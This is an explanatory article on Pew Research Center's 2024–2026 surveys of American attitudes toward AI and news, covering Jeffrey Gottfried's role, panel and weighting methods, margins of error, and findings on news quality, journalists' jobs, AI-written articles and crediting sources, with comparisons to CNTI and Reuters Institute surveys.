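# Jeffrey Gottfried and Pew's surveys of American attitudes toward AI in news

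## Who made the surveys and how they work

The Pew Research Center is an American polling and research organization. Between 2024 and 2026, it asked national samples of U.S. adults about artificial intelligence (AI) and news. The questions covered how AI will affect the news people get and journalists' jobs, how well AI writes news stories, and whether AI programs should credit their sources. Pew also asked how often people get news from AI chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT or Gemini that answer questions in conversation. Other questions covered how often people see AI summaries, the short AI-written answers that search engines show separately from their lists of links.

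Jeffrey Gottfried, an associate director of research at Pew, is one of several people who produced this work. He co-wrote *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), the report that includes the forecasts about news and journalism. His colleagues wrote most of the pieces that deal only with news.

Pew is a subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, its main funder. It describes itself in that report as a "nonpartisan, nonadvocacy fact tank" and takes no policy positions, so a finding that most respondents favor a rule for AI companies is not a recommendation from Pew or Gottfried.

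### Gottfried and the other authors

Before joining Pew Research Center, Jeffrey Gottfried earned his doctorate at the Annenberg School for Communication at the University of Pennsylvania and held a postdoctoral post at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, according to his Pew biography. He spent years at Pew studying news. He wrote or co-wrote reports on trust in the news media, coverage of presidential administrations and misinformation, and he worked on a 2022 survey of American journalists. His methods include opinion surveys, focus groups and content analysis (the systematic coding of what articles or broadcasts contain).

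The biography now lists his field as the internet and technology and their effect on society. The Family Online Safety Institute's biography, *Jeffrey Gottfried*, highlights his reports on AI, social media and the role of digital technology in teenagers' lives.

Gottfried is third of five authors on the April 2025 report, after Colleen McClain and Brian Kennedy and before Monica Anderson and Giancarlo Pasquini. He is first of six on a broader June 2026 report about chatbots, smart devices and AI's impact. That report, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), drew on Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults.

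Most of the writing on news itself takes the form of short reads, Pew's name for brief articles that present a few survey findings, and Gottfried wrote none of the ones that matter here:

- Michael Lipka wrote *Americans largely foresee AI having negative effects on news, journalists*, which came out in the same month as the five-author report and used the same survey of the public.
- Alec Tyson and Brian Kennedy had written about credit for sources a year earlier: Tyson and Kennedy (2024), in *Many Americans think generative AI programs should credit the sources*, dealt with generative AI, meaning programs that produce text or images on request.
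- Kennedy (2025), in *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, covered how people would feel on learning that AI had a hand in various kinds of work, news articles among them.
- Two short reads of December 2026 deal with habits. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, took the chatbots, and Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, took the summaries.

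Luxuan Wang and Sawyer Reed (2026) published a full report from the same survey, *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*, on the same day as those last two.

Gottfried discussed the April 2025 findings in an interview with CNBC Make It, the business channel's site about work and money. It ran as *These jobs are at risk of disappearing in the next 20 years*, and NBC Miami republished it. He said that the views of experts and of the public both need to be "in the room" when people discuss how to develop AI and bring it into jobs. "We're not placing a value judgment on which population is correct," he said. He also said the study "wasn't really designed to understand" differences between men and women. The only occupation he discussed was truck driving, for which he relayed the experts' reasoning about driverless vehicles. He offered no forecast of his own for journalism.

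Gottfried's later public remarks also describe what respondents told Pew. The Next Web quotes a statement he issued with the June 2026 report, in which he says Americans "have a complex relationship with AI," using it while staying skeptical of it. The statement is not his own judgment of AI, let alone of what it will do to newsrooms.

### How Pew finds and questions the public

Every survey of the general public in this report comes from the American Trends Panel, Pew's standing group of adults who have agreed to take surveys regularly. The panel began in 2014 and has roughly 10,000 members, according to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel*. Nobody can volunteer for it, which is the main difference from an opt-in internet poll, where people recruit themselves and the pollster can't know how likely any given person was to take part.

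Since 2018, Pew has recruited panelists by mailing a letter and a small payment to a random sample of households. It draws the sample from the U.S. Postal Service's list of delivery addresses, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. Pew asks for the adult in the household with the next birthday, so that the person most eager to take part doesn't simply volunteer. That adult takes one survey. Dorene Asare-Marfo, the panel's manager, explained in an interview with Pew Research Center that Pew then invites them to take future surveys.

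For each survey, Pew invites either the whole panel or a sample of it. In August 2024 it invited 5,961 members, and 5,410 answered. SSRS, a survey research firm, collected the answers in English and Spanish, 5,195 of them online and 215 in telephone interviews. Telephone interviews matter more in a survey about AI than in most, because an online-only poll would miss the people least likely to have encountered a chatbot. Pew estimated that 5% of adults did not use the internet in 2023. It used to send paper questionnaires to panel members who did not use the internet, and from 2016 it lent them tablets with data plans.

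Pew's respondents are human. Some researchers now experiment with "synthetic" opinion, answers that a language model generates in place of a person's. Deane (2026) rules this out in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*: "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys."

The 91% response rate for August 2024 counts only people who were already in the panel. McClain and colleagues also give a cumulative response rate of about 3%, which is the product of four rates. About 11% of the adults chosen from households answered the first recruitment survey. Of those Pew then invited to join the panel, 73% agreed. Of those who joined, 40% were still active when the August 2024 survey began, and 91% of the active members in the sample responded. The people who responded may differ from everyone else, and Pew has to correct for that as best it can.

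Pew corrects for differences between its respondents and the country by weighting, which makes some respondents count for more than others. If young men without a degree made up 6% of adults but only 3% of respondents, each of their answers would count roughly double. Each panel member starts with a weight that reflects their chance of being recruited. Pew then adjusts the weights until the panel matches the country on a list of known figures, and repeats the adjustment for the people who completed the particular survey. The figures cover age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, region, religion, party affiliation, voter registration, volunteering and how often people use the internet. Most of them come from Census Bureau surveys.

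Weighting corrects only for the characteristics it uses, such as age, education and internet use. If people who dislike technology are less willing to join a survey panel, and that dislike is unrelated to any of those characteristics, the weighted results will still underrepresent them.

### The margin of error

A margin of error is the range around a survey percentage within which the true figure probably lies. For a simple random sample the usual formula is

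margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

Here p is the share giving some answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of respondents. The 1.96 sets the confidence level: if a pollster drew the sample over and over, the range would take in the true figure about 95 times in 100. Pollsters quote the margin for p = 0.5, where it is widest. For the 5,410 respondents of August 2024:

margin = 1.96 × √( 0.25 / 5,410 ) = 1.96 × 0.0068 = 0.0133

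That is 1.3 percentage points. Pew's own stated margin is 1.6.

The gap comes mostly from the weights. When some people's answers count more than others', the result depends more heavily on fewer people, so chance differences in who was sampled affect it more. A standard approximation of the "effective" sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For example, if five of ten respondents have a weight of 1.5 and the other five have a weight of 0.5, the weights add up to 10 and their squares to 12.5. The effective size is 100 / 12.5, or 8, which means the ten responses give about as precise an estimate as eight equally weighted ones.

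The survey's margin of error is 1.6 points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 3,750 people. Pew surveyed 5,410, so the weighting and sample design together reduce the effective sample size by roughly 30%. Part of that loss is deliberate, because Pew invited extra Hispanic men, Black men and Asian adults to measure those groups better, then weighted them back down to their true share of the population. Pew also trims the most extreme weights to limit the loss.

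Three consequences are worth having in hand before any of the results:

- The margin shrinks for lopsided answers. Where only about 10% choose an option, the same arithmetic gives roughly 1 point instead of 1.6.
- It grows for subgroups. The August 2024 survey had 763 respondents aged 18 to 29, and Pew puts their margin at 4.1 points.
- A comparison between two surveys takes in the chance error of both. With a margin of 1.6 points each, the difference between them has a margin of about 2.3, the square root of 1.6² + 1.6².

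None of this covers errors that have nothing to do with chance. A leading question would mislead 5,000 people as easily as 50.

### How Pew chose the AI experts

The April 2025 report also draws on a survey of people who work on AI. No list of such people existed to sample from, so Pew built one by collecting the names of everyone who had presented or published at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. These included NeurIPS, one of the main research conferences in machine learning; FAccT, an academic meeting on fairness and accountability in computing; and trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit New York. After removing people who lived abroad, the researchers had 8,377 names. They found email addresses for 7,933 of these people and wrote to all of them.

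Pew sent the first invitations in August 2024 and got very few replies. It paused, waited for the academic year to begin, rewrote the invitation and tested whether a $25 gift card would increase replies. From October 3, it offered the card to everyone. By the end of October, 1,013 people had completed the survey, a response rate of 12%. In the rest of this report, "AI experts" means these respondents.

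The experts' answers represent only those who responded, as McClain and colleagues note under nearly every chart, because nobody knows the makeup of the whole population of American AI experts. When Pew surveys the general public, it can tell whether it has too few young men by comparing its sample with Census Bureau counts. Among the experts who responded, 74% were men, 66% worked at a college or university and 40% were students. Those shares may match the field, or they may only reflect who had time to answer an email in October. Pew had no benchmark to check them against, so it left the answers unweighted.

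Pew states a margin of error of 3.1 points for the group, which matches the standard formula for a simple random sample of 1,013 people. This margin deserves less trust than the 1.6 points for the public, because the formula measures chance error in a random sample. Pew invited everyone in the group it could reach rather than drawing a random sample, and about seven in eight did not take part.

To qualify, respondents had to confirm that they lived in the United States and that their work or research related to AI. Pew did not screen them for knowledge of journalism, so when they forecast the future of reporters' jobs, they understand the technology but may know no more than anyone else about how newsrooms work.

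After the survey, Pew held 30 interviews with experts who had answered it and agreed to talk further. The interviews took place between October 18 and November 26, 2024, and lasted about half an hour each. Pew picked roughly equal numbers of men and women and of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian experts, partly because too few Black and Hispanic experts had answered the survey for Pew to report their results separately. The interviewers asked about AI's impact on society, representation among the people who design AI, bias and regulation, but news was not a set topic.

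### The surveys used for the findings on news

Pew publishes a table for its surveys, called a topline, that gives the exact wording of each question and the share of people who chose each answer. The 2025 survey on chatbots and summaries appears below because Haner and Eddy measure change against it.

| Field dates | Sample | Subject | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb. 7–11, 2024 | 10,133 adults | Whether generative AI programs should credit their sources | Tyson and Kennedy |
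| Aug. 12–18, 2024 | 5,410 adults | AI's effect on news and journalists' jobs over 20 years; AI as a writer of news | McClain and colleagues; Lipka |
| Aug. 14–Oct. 31, 2024 | 1,013 AI experts | AI's effect on news and journalists' jobs over 20 years | McClain and colleagues |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 5,023 adults | Reactions to learning that AI was involved in a piece of work, including a news article | Kennedy |
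| August 2025 | 5,153 adults | News from AI chatbots; AI summaries in search results | Earlier figures in Haner and Eddy |
| Aug. 24–30, 2026 | 5,166 adults | News from AI chatbots; AI summaries; search engines as a route to news | Haner; Eddy; Wang and Reed |

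## What the public, AI experts and journalists expect AI to do to news

In Pew's August 2024 survey, about half of Americans expected AI to make the news worse over the next 20 years, and about six in ten expected it to lead to fewer jobs for journalists. AI experts gave nearly the same answers, although they were far more hopeful than the public about most other things AI might change. Pew did not ask journalists these questions, so evidence of their expectations comes from other organizations, which asked different questions.

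The forecasts cover the 20 years to 2044, so nobody can yet tell whether they are right. They show what people thought was likely in the summer and fall of 2024.

### The two forecasts

Pew asked what impact AI will have on ten areas of American life over the next 20 years, including "the news people get." Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire* (2025) shows that Pew randomly split panel members into two groups and asked each about five of the areas. As a result, 2,709 adults and 484 experts answered the question about news. By the usual calculation, halving the samples widens the margin of error from 1.6 points to about 2.3 for the public, and from 3.1 to about 4.5 for the experts.

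Pew Research Center's *Topline* (2025) gives the full spread of answers:

| AI's impact on the news people get | U.S. adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 2% | 7% |
| Somewhat positive | 8% | 11% |
| Equally positive and negative | 23% | 22% |
| Somewhat negative | 26% | 36% |
| Very negative | 24% | 20% |
| Not sure | 16% | 4% |

The shares of the public giving the two negative answers add up to 50%, but McClain and colleagues report 51%, almost certainly because of rounding. If the exact shares were 24.3% and 26.4%, each would round down, but their sum, 50.7%, would round up. One-point gaps appear elsewhere, in both directions. McClain and colleagues report that 17% of the public expect AI to be good for the country overall, but the topline's figures add up to 16%. For experts' hopes about schools, they report 61%, while the topline's figures add up to 62%.

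The scale had no option for people who expect AI to make little difference to news. They had to choose "equally positive and negative," say they weren't sure or skip the question, so the 23% in the middle may include both people who expect large effects that cancel out and people who expect hardly any effect. The phrase "the news people get" is also broad. Respondents could have been thinking of a newspaper that uses AI to write stories, a chatbot that garbles them or a fake video on social media, and their answers don't show which.

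Pew also asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs for journalists over the same 20 years. Among the public, 59% said fewer, 5% said more, 17% said it would not make much difference and 19% weren't sure. "Fewer" could mean anything from a slight decline to the near-disappearance of the occupation, so the 59% doesn't show how large people expect the losses to be.

### Which Americans are more pessimistic

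Party makes little difference. Pew Research Center's short read by Michael Lipka reports that 54% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats, including independents who lean toward each party, expect AI to have a negative effect on news. Because half the sample answered the question, a 5-point gap is about the smallest that Pew could distinguish from chance. The similarity is a little surprising because Republicans trust national news organizations much less than Democrats do. People who think the news is already bad might have expected AI to improve it, or might have seen less to lose.

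Education makes more difference. Among college graduates, 56% expect a negative effect, compared with 54% of people with some college education and 44% of those with less schooling. Lipka does not report what the least educated group chose instead, so they may be more hopeful about AI and news or just less willing to guess.

Among respondents who said AI would be good for the United States overall, only 34% expected it to improve the news people get. Another 27% expected it to harm the news, and 27% expected good and bad in equal measure. This group made up only about a sixth of the public, or roughly 450 of the people who answered the news question, so the gap between 34% and 27% could be due to chance. Still, about two-thirds of the group did not expect AI to improve the news, which suggests that pessimism about news does not come only from a general dislike of AI.

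### Why the experts' agreement stands out

The experts surveyed were optimists by a wide margin. Asked about AI's impact on the country, 56% said it would be positive, compared with 17% of the public. On news, the same percentage of experts, 56%, said it would be negative. McClain and colleagues report the share of each group that expected a positive effect in these areas:

| Area | U.S. adults | AI experts | Gap in points |
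|---|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | 23% | 73% | 50 |
| The economy | 21% | 69% | 48 |
| Medical care | 44% | 84% | 40 |
| K-12 education | 24% | 61% | 37 |
| Arts and entertainment | 20% | 48% | 28 |
| The news people get | 10% | 18% | 8 |
| Elections | 9% | 11% | 2 |

Of the ten areas, only elections had a smaller gap than news. The experts were still somewhat more hopeful about news than the public, and the 8-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The public was more likely to give a negative answer, 56% to 51%, but that difference is about the size of the margin of error for the comparison. The public's negative answers were also stronger, divided almost evenly between "somewhat" and "very," while most of the experts' negative answers were "somewhat."

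Jobs show a similar pattern. Among the public, 64% said AI would lead to fewer jobs overall, compared with 39% of experts. A third of the experts expected little difference and 19% expected more jobs. But the two groups nearly agreed about journalists, with 59% of the public and 60% of experts expecting fewer jobs. Of the ten occupations Pew asked about, most of the public expected losses only for journalists, cashiers and factory workers. Most experts expected losses for those three and for truck drivers.

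The public and AI experts also agreed about some occupations other than journalism. In both groups, 73% expected fewer cashiers, and about half expected fewer software engineers. They differed on truck drivers, with 62% of experts expecting fewer, compared with 33% of the public.

Similar shares of the public (59%) and AI experts (60%) expected AI to lead to fewer jobs for journalists, but 19% of the public was unsure, compared with 6% of experts. Among those who made a forecast, the gap was wider, with about 73% of the public and 64% of experts expecting fewer jobs. Many of the remaining experts thought AI would not make much difference. Excluding the unsure brings the groups closer together on news itself, where about 60% of the public and 58% of experts expected AI to have a negative effect.

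Pew did not ask either group to explain its forecast about news, but answers to another question in the same survey suggest a possible reason. Seven in ten experts and 66% of the public were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, according to McClain and colleagues. This was one of the few worries that experts shared as strongly as the public. By comparison, 25% of experts and 56% of the public were that concerned about job losses. News and elections both depend on people having accurate information, and they were the two areas, out of ten, where the fewest experts expected AI to have a positive effect. In a follow-up interview, one expert said misinformation had always been a problem with technology, but "you can now do misinformation at scale."

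The agreement between AI experts and the public would be stronger evidence if the two groups had reached their views separately, but they hear many of the same warnings about fake images and failing newspapers. The experts' answers do show, at least for the people who responded, that pessimism about AI and news doesn't come only from unfamiliarity with the technology.

### The nearest update since 2024

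Pew does not appear to have published a second set of results on the news question. The closest question, in its February 2026 survey, was about society as a whole, and Gottfried and his colleagues reported the results that June. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports that 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years and 40% expected a negative one. People were less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives, which Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports 23% expected to be positive and 31% negative.

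In August 2024, the corresponding answers about AI's impact on "the U.S." were 17% positive and 35% negative. The positive share has barely changed since then, but the negative share has risen by 5 points. That is more than chance would explain with samples of this size, though part of the rise could come from asking about society instead of the country.

Over the same period, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49%, but adults did not become more positive about AI's future. Young adults were the most likely to expect AI to harm society and to harm them personally (McClain, 2026, *How Americans' opinions and use of AI differ by age*).

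The 2026 figures don't measure what people now expect AI to do to news. In 2024, the public was already more negative about AI's effect on news than about its effect on the country, and nothing in the 2026 figures suggests that people have become more optimistic. But people can become more negative about AI for other reasons, such as its effect on jobs, without changing their minds about what it will do to journalism.

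### What Pew's 2022 survey of journalists can show

Gottfried was the first author of a large Pew survey of American journalists. *Journalists Sense Turmoil in Their Industry Amid Continued Passion for Their Work* (Gottfried, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) reported the answers of 11,889 people who report, edit or create original news stories. As with the AI experts, no complete list of the profession existed, so Pew built a sample of more than 160,000 names from commercial databases and lists of news organizations. Pew weighted the responses to match that larger list on job title, type of outlet, freelance status and location.

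Pew Research Center asked journalists some of the same questions it asked the public in two surveys at about the same time, and the two groups' answers were often far apart. Among journalists, 65% thought news organizations did a good job of reporting the news accurately, compared with 35% of the public. Three-quarters of journalists, but only 39% of the public, saw a major problem in people with the same politics getting their news from the same outlets. In Pew's *U.S. journalists differ from the public in their views of ‘bothsidesism’*, 55% of journalists said that every side of an issue does not always deserve equal coverage. Among the public, 22% agreed, while 76% said journalists should always strive to give every side equal coverage.

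Pew Research Center (2022) asked journalists how much their organization relied on articles or other content generated by AI. Just 1% said a lot and 7% said a little, while 62% said not at all and 29% weren't sure. The question was about current practice, not expectations, and the survey ended in March 2022, eight months before the public launch of ChatGPT.

The survey also found that 42% of journalists were at least somewhat concerned about their job security. That worry predates the current wave of AI tools, so journalists' anxiety in surveys today can't all be attributed to AI. Journalists and the public saw so much else about news differently in 2022 that there is reason not to assume they share a view of AI and news, but the 2022 results don't show what journalists' view is.

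### What journalists expect from AI

Three surveys from the fall of 2024 come closer. Two are by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research center that studies how technology affects journalism. CNTI's *Journalists Believe Technology is Improving Their Work* draws on 433 journalists in 63 countries. CNTI's *What the Public Wants from Journalism in the Age of AI* covers 4,037 members of the public in the United States, Australia, Brazil and South Africa. The third survey, in Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, reached 1,004 journalists in the United Kingdom. Their questions differ from Pew's and from one another:

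| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Favorable | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | U.S. adults | AI's impact on the news people get, over 20 years | 10% | 51% |
| CNTI | Journalists worldwide | AI's effect on "enabling an informed public" | 36% | 21% |
| CNTI | The public in the U.S. and Australia | AI's effect on journalists' ability to report | 15–18% | 28–41% |
| Reuters Institute | UK journalists | Whether AI is a large opportunity for journalism, or a large threat to it | 15% | 62% |

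CNTI's survey of journalists is the only one in which favorable answers outnumber unfavorable ones. It makes journalists look more hopeful than the public, mostly because of who took part. CNTI recruited through journalism organizations, email groups and Slack channels, and it notes in *About This Study* that the results describe only the people who responded. Of the 433 respondents, 62% lived in the Global South, CNTI's term for a group of generally less wealthy countries. Positive views of AI outnumbered negative ones there by five to one, while in the wealthier Global North, which includes the United States, negative views outnumbered positive ones by almost three to one.

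The journalists most like Pew's respondents leaned the same way as the public, but too few of them were American to support a stronger conclusion. CNTI's *What It Means to Do Journalism in the Age of AI* (2025) lists 65 respondents from the United States. Even a random sample of 65 would have a margin of error of about 12 points, and 78 of the 433 journalists surveyed worldwide dropped out before the section with the AI question.

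The wording also makes the answers harder to interpret. CNTI set no time horizon and offered "neutral" as the middle answer, which 38% of journalists chose. As CNTI notes, some of them may expect good and bad effects to balance out, while others may doubt that AI will matter much. CNTI is also cautious in comparing this result with the 69% of journalists who were positive about technology in general, because that question was about their own work, while the AI question was about how well informed the public would be.

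CNTI's survey of the public shows the same geographic divide. At least 46% of people in both Brazil and South Africa expected AI to help journalists report on events, while Americans and Australians were more negative than positive. The American results are less negative than Pew's, but CNTI asked a narrower question. Someone could believe that AI will help a reporter search documents and still expect it to fill the internet with junk. CNTI also surveyed Americans online and people in the other three countries by telephone, and people sometimes answer differently when speaking to an interviewer than when filling in a form online.

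The UK survey is the best evidence of what journalists think. Its researchers invited 18,263 people, chosen at random from a list of about 40,000 in a commercial database, and checked that each respondent worked as a journalist. At least 5.5% of those invited ended up in the final sample, which is low even compared with the 12% for Pew's AI experts. Compared with census figures, the respondents were older and somewhat more likely to be men. The Reuters Institute gives a margin of error of 3 points for some questions and up to 6 for others.

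The UK researchers asked journalists about threat and opportunity separately. Of those surveyed, 56% saw a large threat but no large opportunity, 9% saw the reverse, 5% saw both, and 29% saw neither. A "threat to journalism" may mean lost jobs, lost trust or worse reporting, so the 62% is not directly comparable with either of Pew's forecasts. It does show that pessimism is common among UK journalists, and the UK public leans the same way. In a separate survey that the Reuters Institute cites, 44% of the public thought generative AI would make their experience of interacting with the news media worse, and 12% thought it would make it better.

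Journalists who used AI every day were much more hopeful. Among them, 45% saw a large opportunity and 48% a large threat. The Reuters Institute takes this as a sign that using AI shapes attitudes to it. That may be right, but the survey questioned each journalist only once, and those who already liked AI may have been more likely to start using it.

Journalists' optimism about AI was linked less strongly to knowing about it than to using it. Those who correctly answered at least five of six true-or-false questions about AI were more likely than average to see it as a large opportunity. But they were about as likely as other journalists to see it as a large threat, and they tended to worry more about its effects on things like accuracy and public trust. Pew's AI experts were also at least as negative about AI's effect on news as the general public.

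## How Americans judge AI-written news and the duty to credit sources

Pew has asked Americans what they think of AI-written articles they might read now, as well as what they expect over the next 20 years. Press coverage tends to merge the questions about current attitudes, but Pew asked separately how well AI would write a news story, how much people worry about getting inaccurate information from AI, how they would react to learning that AI wrote an article, and whether AI programs should credit their sources.

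eMarketer's *US adults fear AI will erode news quality and jobs, survey finds*, a market research company's summary of the April 2025 findings, is an example of how the meaning can drift. It reported that 41% of people say AI-written articles are worse than human ones, though Pew had shown nobody an article and had asked only how AI would do. It turned concern about inaccurate information into worry about "misinformation," a word that often implies an intent to deceive. It also put the share who foresee "any potential benefits" at 10%, leaving out the 23% who expected good and bad effects in equal measure.

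Pew's published figures don't show how many of the people who think AI writes badly also want it to name its sources.

### How well AI would write a news story

In August 2024, Pew asked Americans how well AI, as it stood then, would write a news story compared with people who do that for a living. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152* (2025), 41% said worse, 19% better and 20% about the same, while 20% weren't sure. So 39% thought AI would do at least as well as a professional, almost as many as thought it would do worse.

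AI experts were more likely than the public to say AI would do a better job (33%) and also more likely to say it would do a worse job (47%), because only 4% of them were unsure. Among people who gave an opinion, the two groups answered similarly, with about half of each expecting AI to do worse.

Americans were also not unusually doubtful about AI's ability to write news. Among the eight tasks Pew asked about, they were more doubtful about its ability to make hiring decisions (51% said it would do worse than people), decide on parole (49%), provide customer service (47%) and write songs (43%). But news was among the three areas of life where the fewest people expected AI to do good over the next 20 years. This suggests that people are pessimistic about AI in news for reasons beyond a belief that it writes badly.

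Political party made little difference here too. In Pew Research Center's short read by Michael Lipka, 21% of Republicans and 18% of Democrats thought AI would write a news story better than journalists. People with at least some college education were more likely than others to think AI would do worse.

Pew left respondents to decide whether writing a news story meant only turning notes into clear prose or also included finding out what happened. A person who thinks AI writes good sentences but can't go and interview a witness could reasonably have answered either way.

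Respondents were also judging the AI of summer 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then. The 41% is not evidence of how well current models write or how Americans would rate them now.

### Worry about inaccurate information and bias

The same Pew Research Center survey asked how concerned people were about each of seven possible problems with AI. For "people getting inaccurate information from AI," 34% were extremely concerned, 32% were very concerned, 26% were somewhat concerned, and 7% had little or no concern.

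That wording doesn't mention news, so someone picturing a chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine answered the same question as someone picturing a misreported election result. The question also asks about "people," so respondents who trust themselves to spot mistakes could still worry about everyone else.

Among the public, 66% were extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information from AI. It ranked third among the public's concerns, behind AI impersonating people (78%) and the misuse of personal information (about 70%), but first among the experts'. Republicans (67%) and Democrats (68%) were almost equally concerned about it.

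How much people worry about AI doesn't show how often it gets things wrong or how often they have come across errors themselves. On the latter, Haner reports that 57% of people who get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

The list also included "bias in decisions made by AI." Among the public, 29% expressed extreme concern about it and another 26% strong concern. The total, 55%, was the lowest of the seven by one point and the same as the experts' total. The word "decisions" suggests matters such as hiring, loans and parole, which all came up elsewhere in the survey, rather than the slant of a news report.

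None of the published questions from that survey were about bias in AI-written news, so the 55% isn't evidence that Americans expect such bias. Some people who distrust newspapers might expect AI to be fairer.

### Learning afterward that AI wrote the article

In June 2025, Pew asked people to imagine reading an article on a news website they visit often, feeling that they learned a lot, and later finding out that AI wrote it. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025), 56% said they would feel less confident about what they had learned, 7% said they would feel more confident, and 36% said their views would not change.

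Kennedy, who wrote the short read on these results with Eileen Yam, describes the 7% as people who would like the article more, but the question was about confidence. The difference matters because a reader can like an article and still doubt it.

Pew tried seven such scenarios and gave each person three or four of them, so about 2,500 people answered the one about news.

| What AI turns out to have done | More positive | More negative | No change |
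|---|---|---|---|
| Written a local candidate's speech | 3% | 71% | 25% |
| Decided on a loan application | 8% | 57% | 35% |
| Written a news article | 7% | 56% | 36% |
| Made a painting | 3% | 49% | 48% |
| Recommended a medical treatment | 13% | 45% | 41% |
| Answered a customer service query | 6% | 41% | 53% |
| Created a song | 3% | 38% | 58% |

News falls between the speech and the song, probably in part because the three serve different purposes. A good song sounds just as good whoever made it, and most people said their opinion of it wouldn't change. A speech is supposed to show what a candidate thinks, so words the candidate didn't write reflect on the candidate. Readers mostly can't check a news article's claims themselves, so it helps to know that somebody did. However, Pew didn't ask for reasons, and the answer choices also differed, with respondents rating their liking for the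 song, their opinion of the candidate and their confidence in the article's content.

The news scenario tests attitudes to AI authorship better than the question about skill, because it specifies that the imagined reader has already learned a lot from the article. But it also includes a surprise, so some of the 56% may have been reacting to the fact that a website they trusted hadn't disclosed its use of AI. They might have been less bothered if the article had been clearly labeled at the top. The scenario also doesn't mention an editor, so respondents had to guess whether anyone had checked the article before it was published.

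White adults were the most likely to react badly to the AI-written article, at 62%, compared with 51% of Asian, 44% of Hispanic and 42% of Black adults. Kennedy reports large age gaps for art but none for news. Among adults under 30, 53% would like the song less, twice the share among people 65 and older.

### Telling AI from human work

Readers can react to AI authorship only if they know about it. In the same June 2025 survey, 76% of adults said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or people had made pictures, videos and text. Yet 53% were not too confident or not at all confident that they could, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). Another 35% were somewhat confident, and only 12% were extremely or very confident. The questions covered all three kinds of material together, so they don't show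 how well people think they can recognize an AI-written news article.

They have some reason to doubt themselves, since AI text is now common online. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Chavda (2026) reports that one in ten of 10,000 randomly sampled webpages, collected by Pew in July 2026, showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. But a random sample of webpages doesn't represent what people read, and most webpages aren't news.

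The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), by Felix Simon, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen and Richard Fletcher, covers AI in newsrooms in more detail than Pew's survey. In almost the same weeks as Pew's survey, the polling company YouGov questioned about 2,000 people for the report in each of six countries, including the United States. Among Americans, 16% said they saw labels on AI-assisted news every day, and 17% said they always or often came across news stories that they suspected of using AI without a label.

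The researchers also asked how comfortable people were with news that involved AI to different degrees. Averaged over the six countries, the shares who were very or somewhat comfortable were:

- 12% for news made entirely by AI
- 21% for news made mostly by AI with some human oversight
- 43% for news made mostly by a human with some help from AI
- 62% for news made entirely by a human journalist

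People preferred human-led news in the United States and the other five countries, though those percentages are not specific to the United States. The preference was strongest in Denmark and the UK and weaker in Japan and Argentina. The 12% should be compared with the 62% who were comfortable with news that involved no AI, since more than a third of people weren't comfortable even with that.

These results show how comfort with AI-made news varies with human involvement, which Pew's scenario leaves out. Adding human oversight raised comfort by only 9 points, while putting a human in charge raised it by another 22. The first gain may be small partly because people doubt that the oversight happens. Across the six countries, just 33% thought journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it. People were also more comfortable with AI correcting spelling and grammar (55%) than with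 an artificial presenter or author (19%).

The Reuters Institute used opt-in online panels, which tend to overrepresent educated and politically active people. Comfort also differs from confidence in what an article says. Opinion leans the same way in both surveys, but their percentages can't be compared.

### Whether AI should credit its sources

In February 2024, Pew asked Americans whether generative AI programs need to credit their sources. Pew explained that these programs "review large amounts of information" to produce their responses, then asked which of two statements came closer to respondents' views. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 142* (2024) gives the full wording. A majority, 54%, said the programs need to credit their sources "because they rely on work done by others," while 14% said they don't need to because they rely on information "widely available online."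 The remaining 32% weren't sure.

Because each option included a reason, none exactly fitted a person who wanted credit so that readers could check the facts but didn't much care about the original writers.

Pew then asked whether the programs "should have to credit the sources they rely on" in seven particular cases:

| If an AI program does this | Should have to credit | Should not have to | Not sure |
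|---|---|---|---|
| Matches what a journalist wrote nearly word-for-word | 75% | 6% | 19% |
| Makes images in a current artist's style | 67% | 11% | 21% |
| Imitates a current author's style | 67% | 11% | 22% |
| Imitates a famous author who died long ago | 65% | 14% | 21% |
| Gives information that many news organizations reported | 61% | 16% | 22% |
| Drafts a script in the style of a popular movie | 61% | 13% | 25% |
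| Summarizes information about the U.S. population | 60% | 16% | 23% |

Support for credit is 21 points higher in the word-for-word case than on the general question, while the unsure share is 13 points lower and the share against credit is 8 points lower. Many people who have no rule for AI in general seem to have a view once they can picture a particular journalist whose sentences a program has reused.

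Some of the rise may come from the wording, because the questions about particular cases left out the built-in reasons. The two news cases are easier to compare because they used the same question and each went to a random half of the sample, about 5,000 people. Support for crediting sources was 75% for near-copied text and 61% for widely reported facts. Chance can't plausibly explain a 14-point gap in samples that large, so copying someone's words does strengthen the demand for credit.

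Still, most people wanted credit given when no single outlet could claim the information as its own. Only 16% said credit was unnecessary, although this case closely resembles the reason Pew had offered for not giving credit, that the material is widely available.

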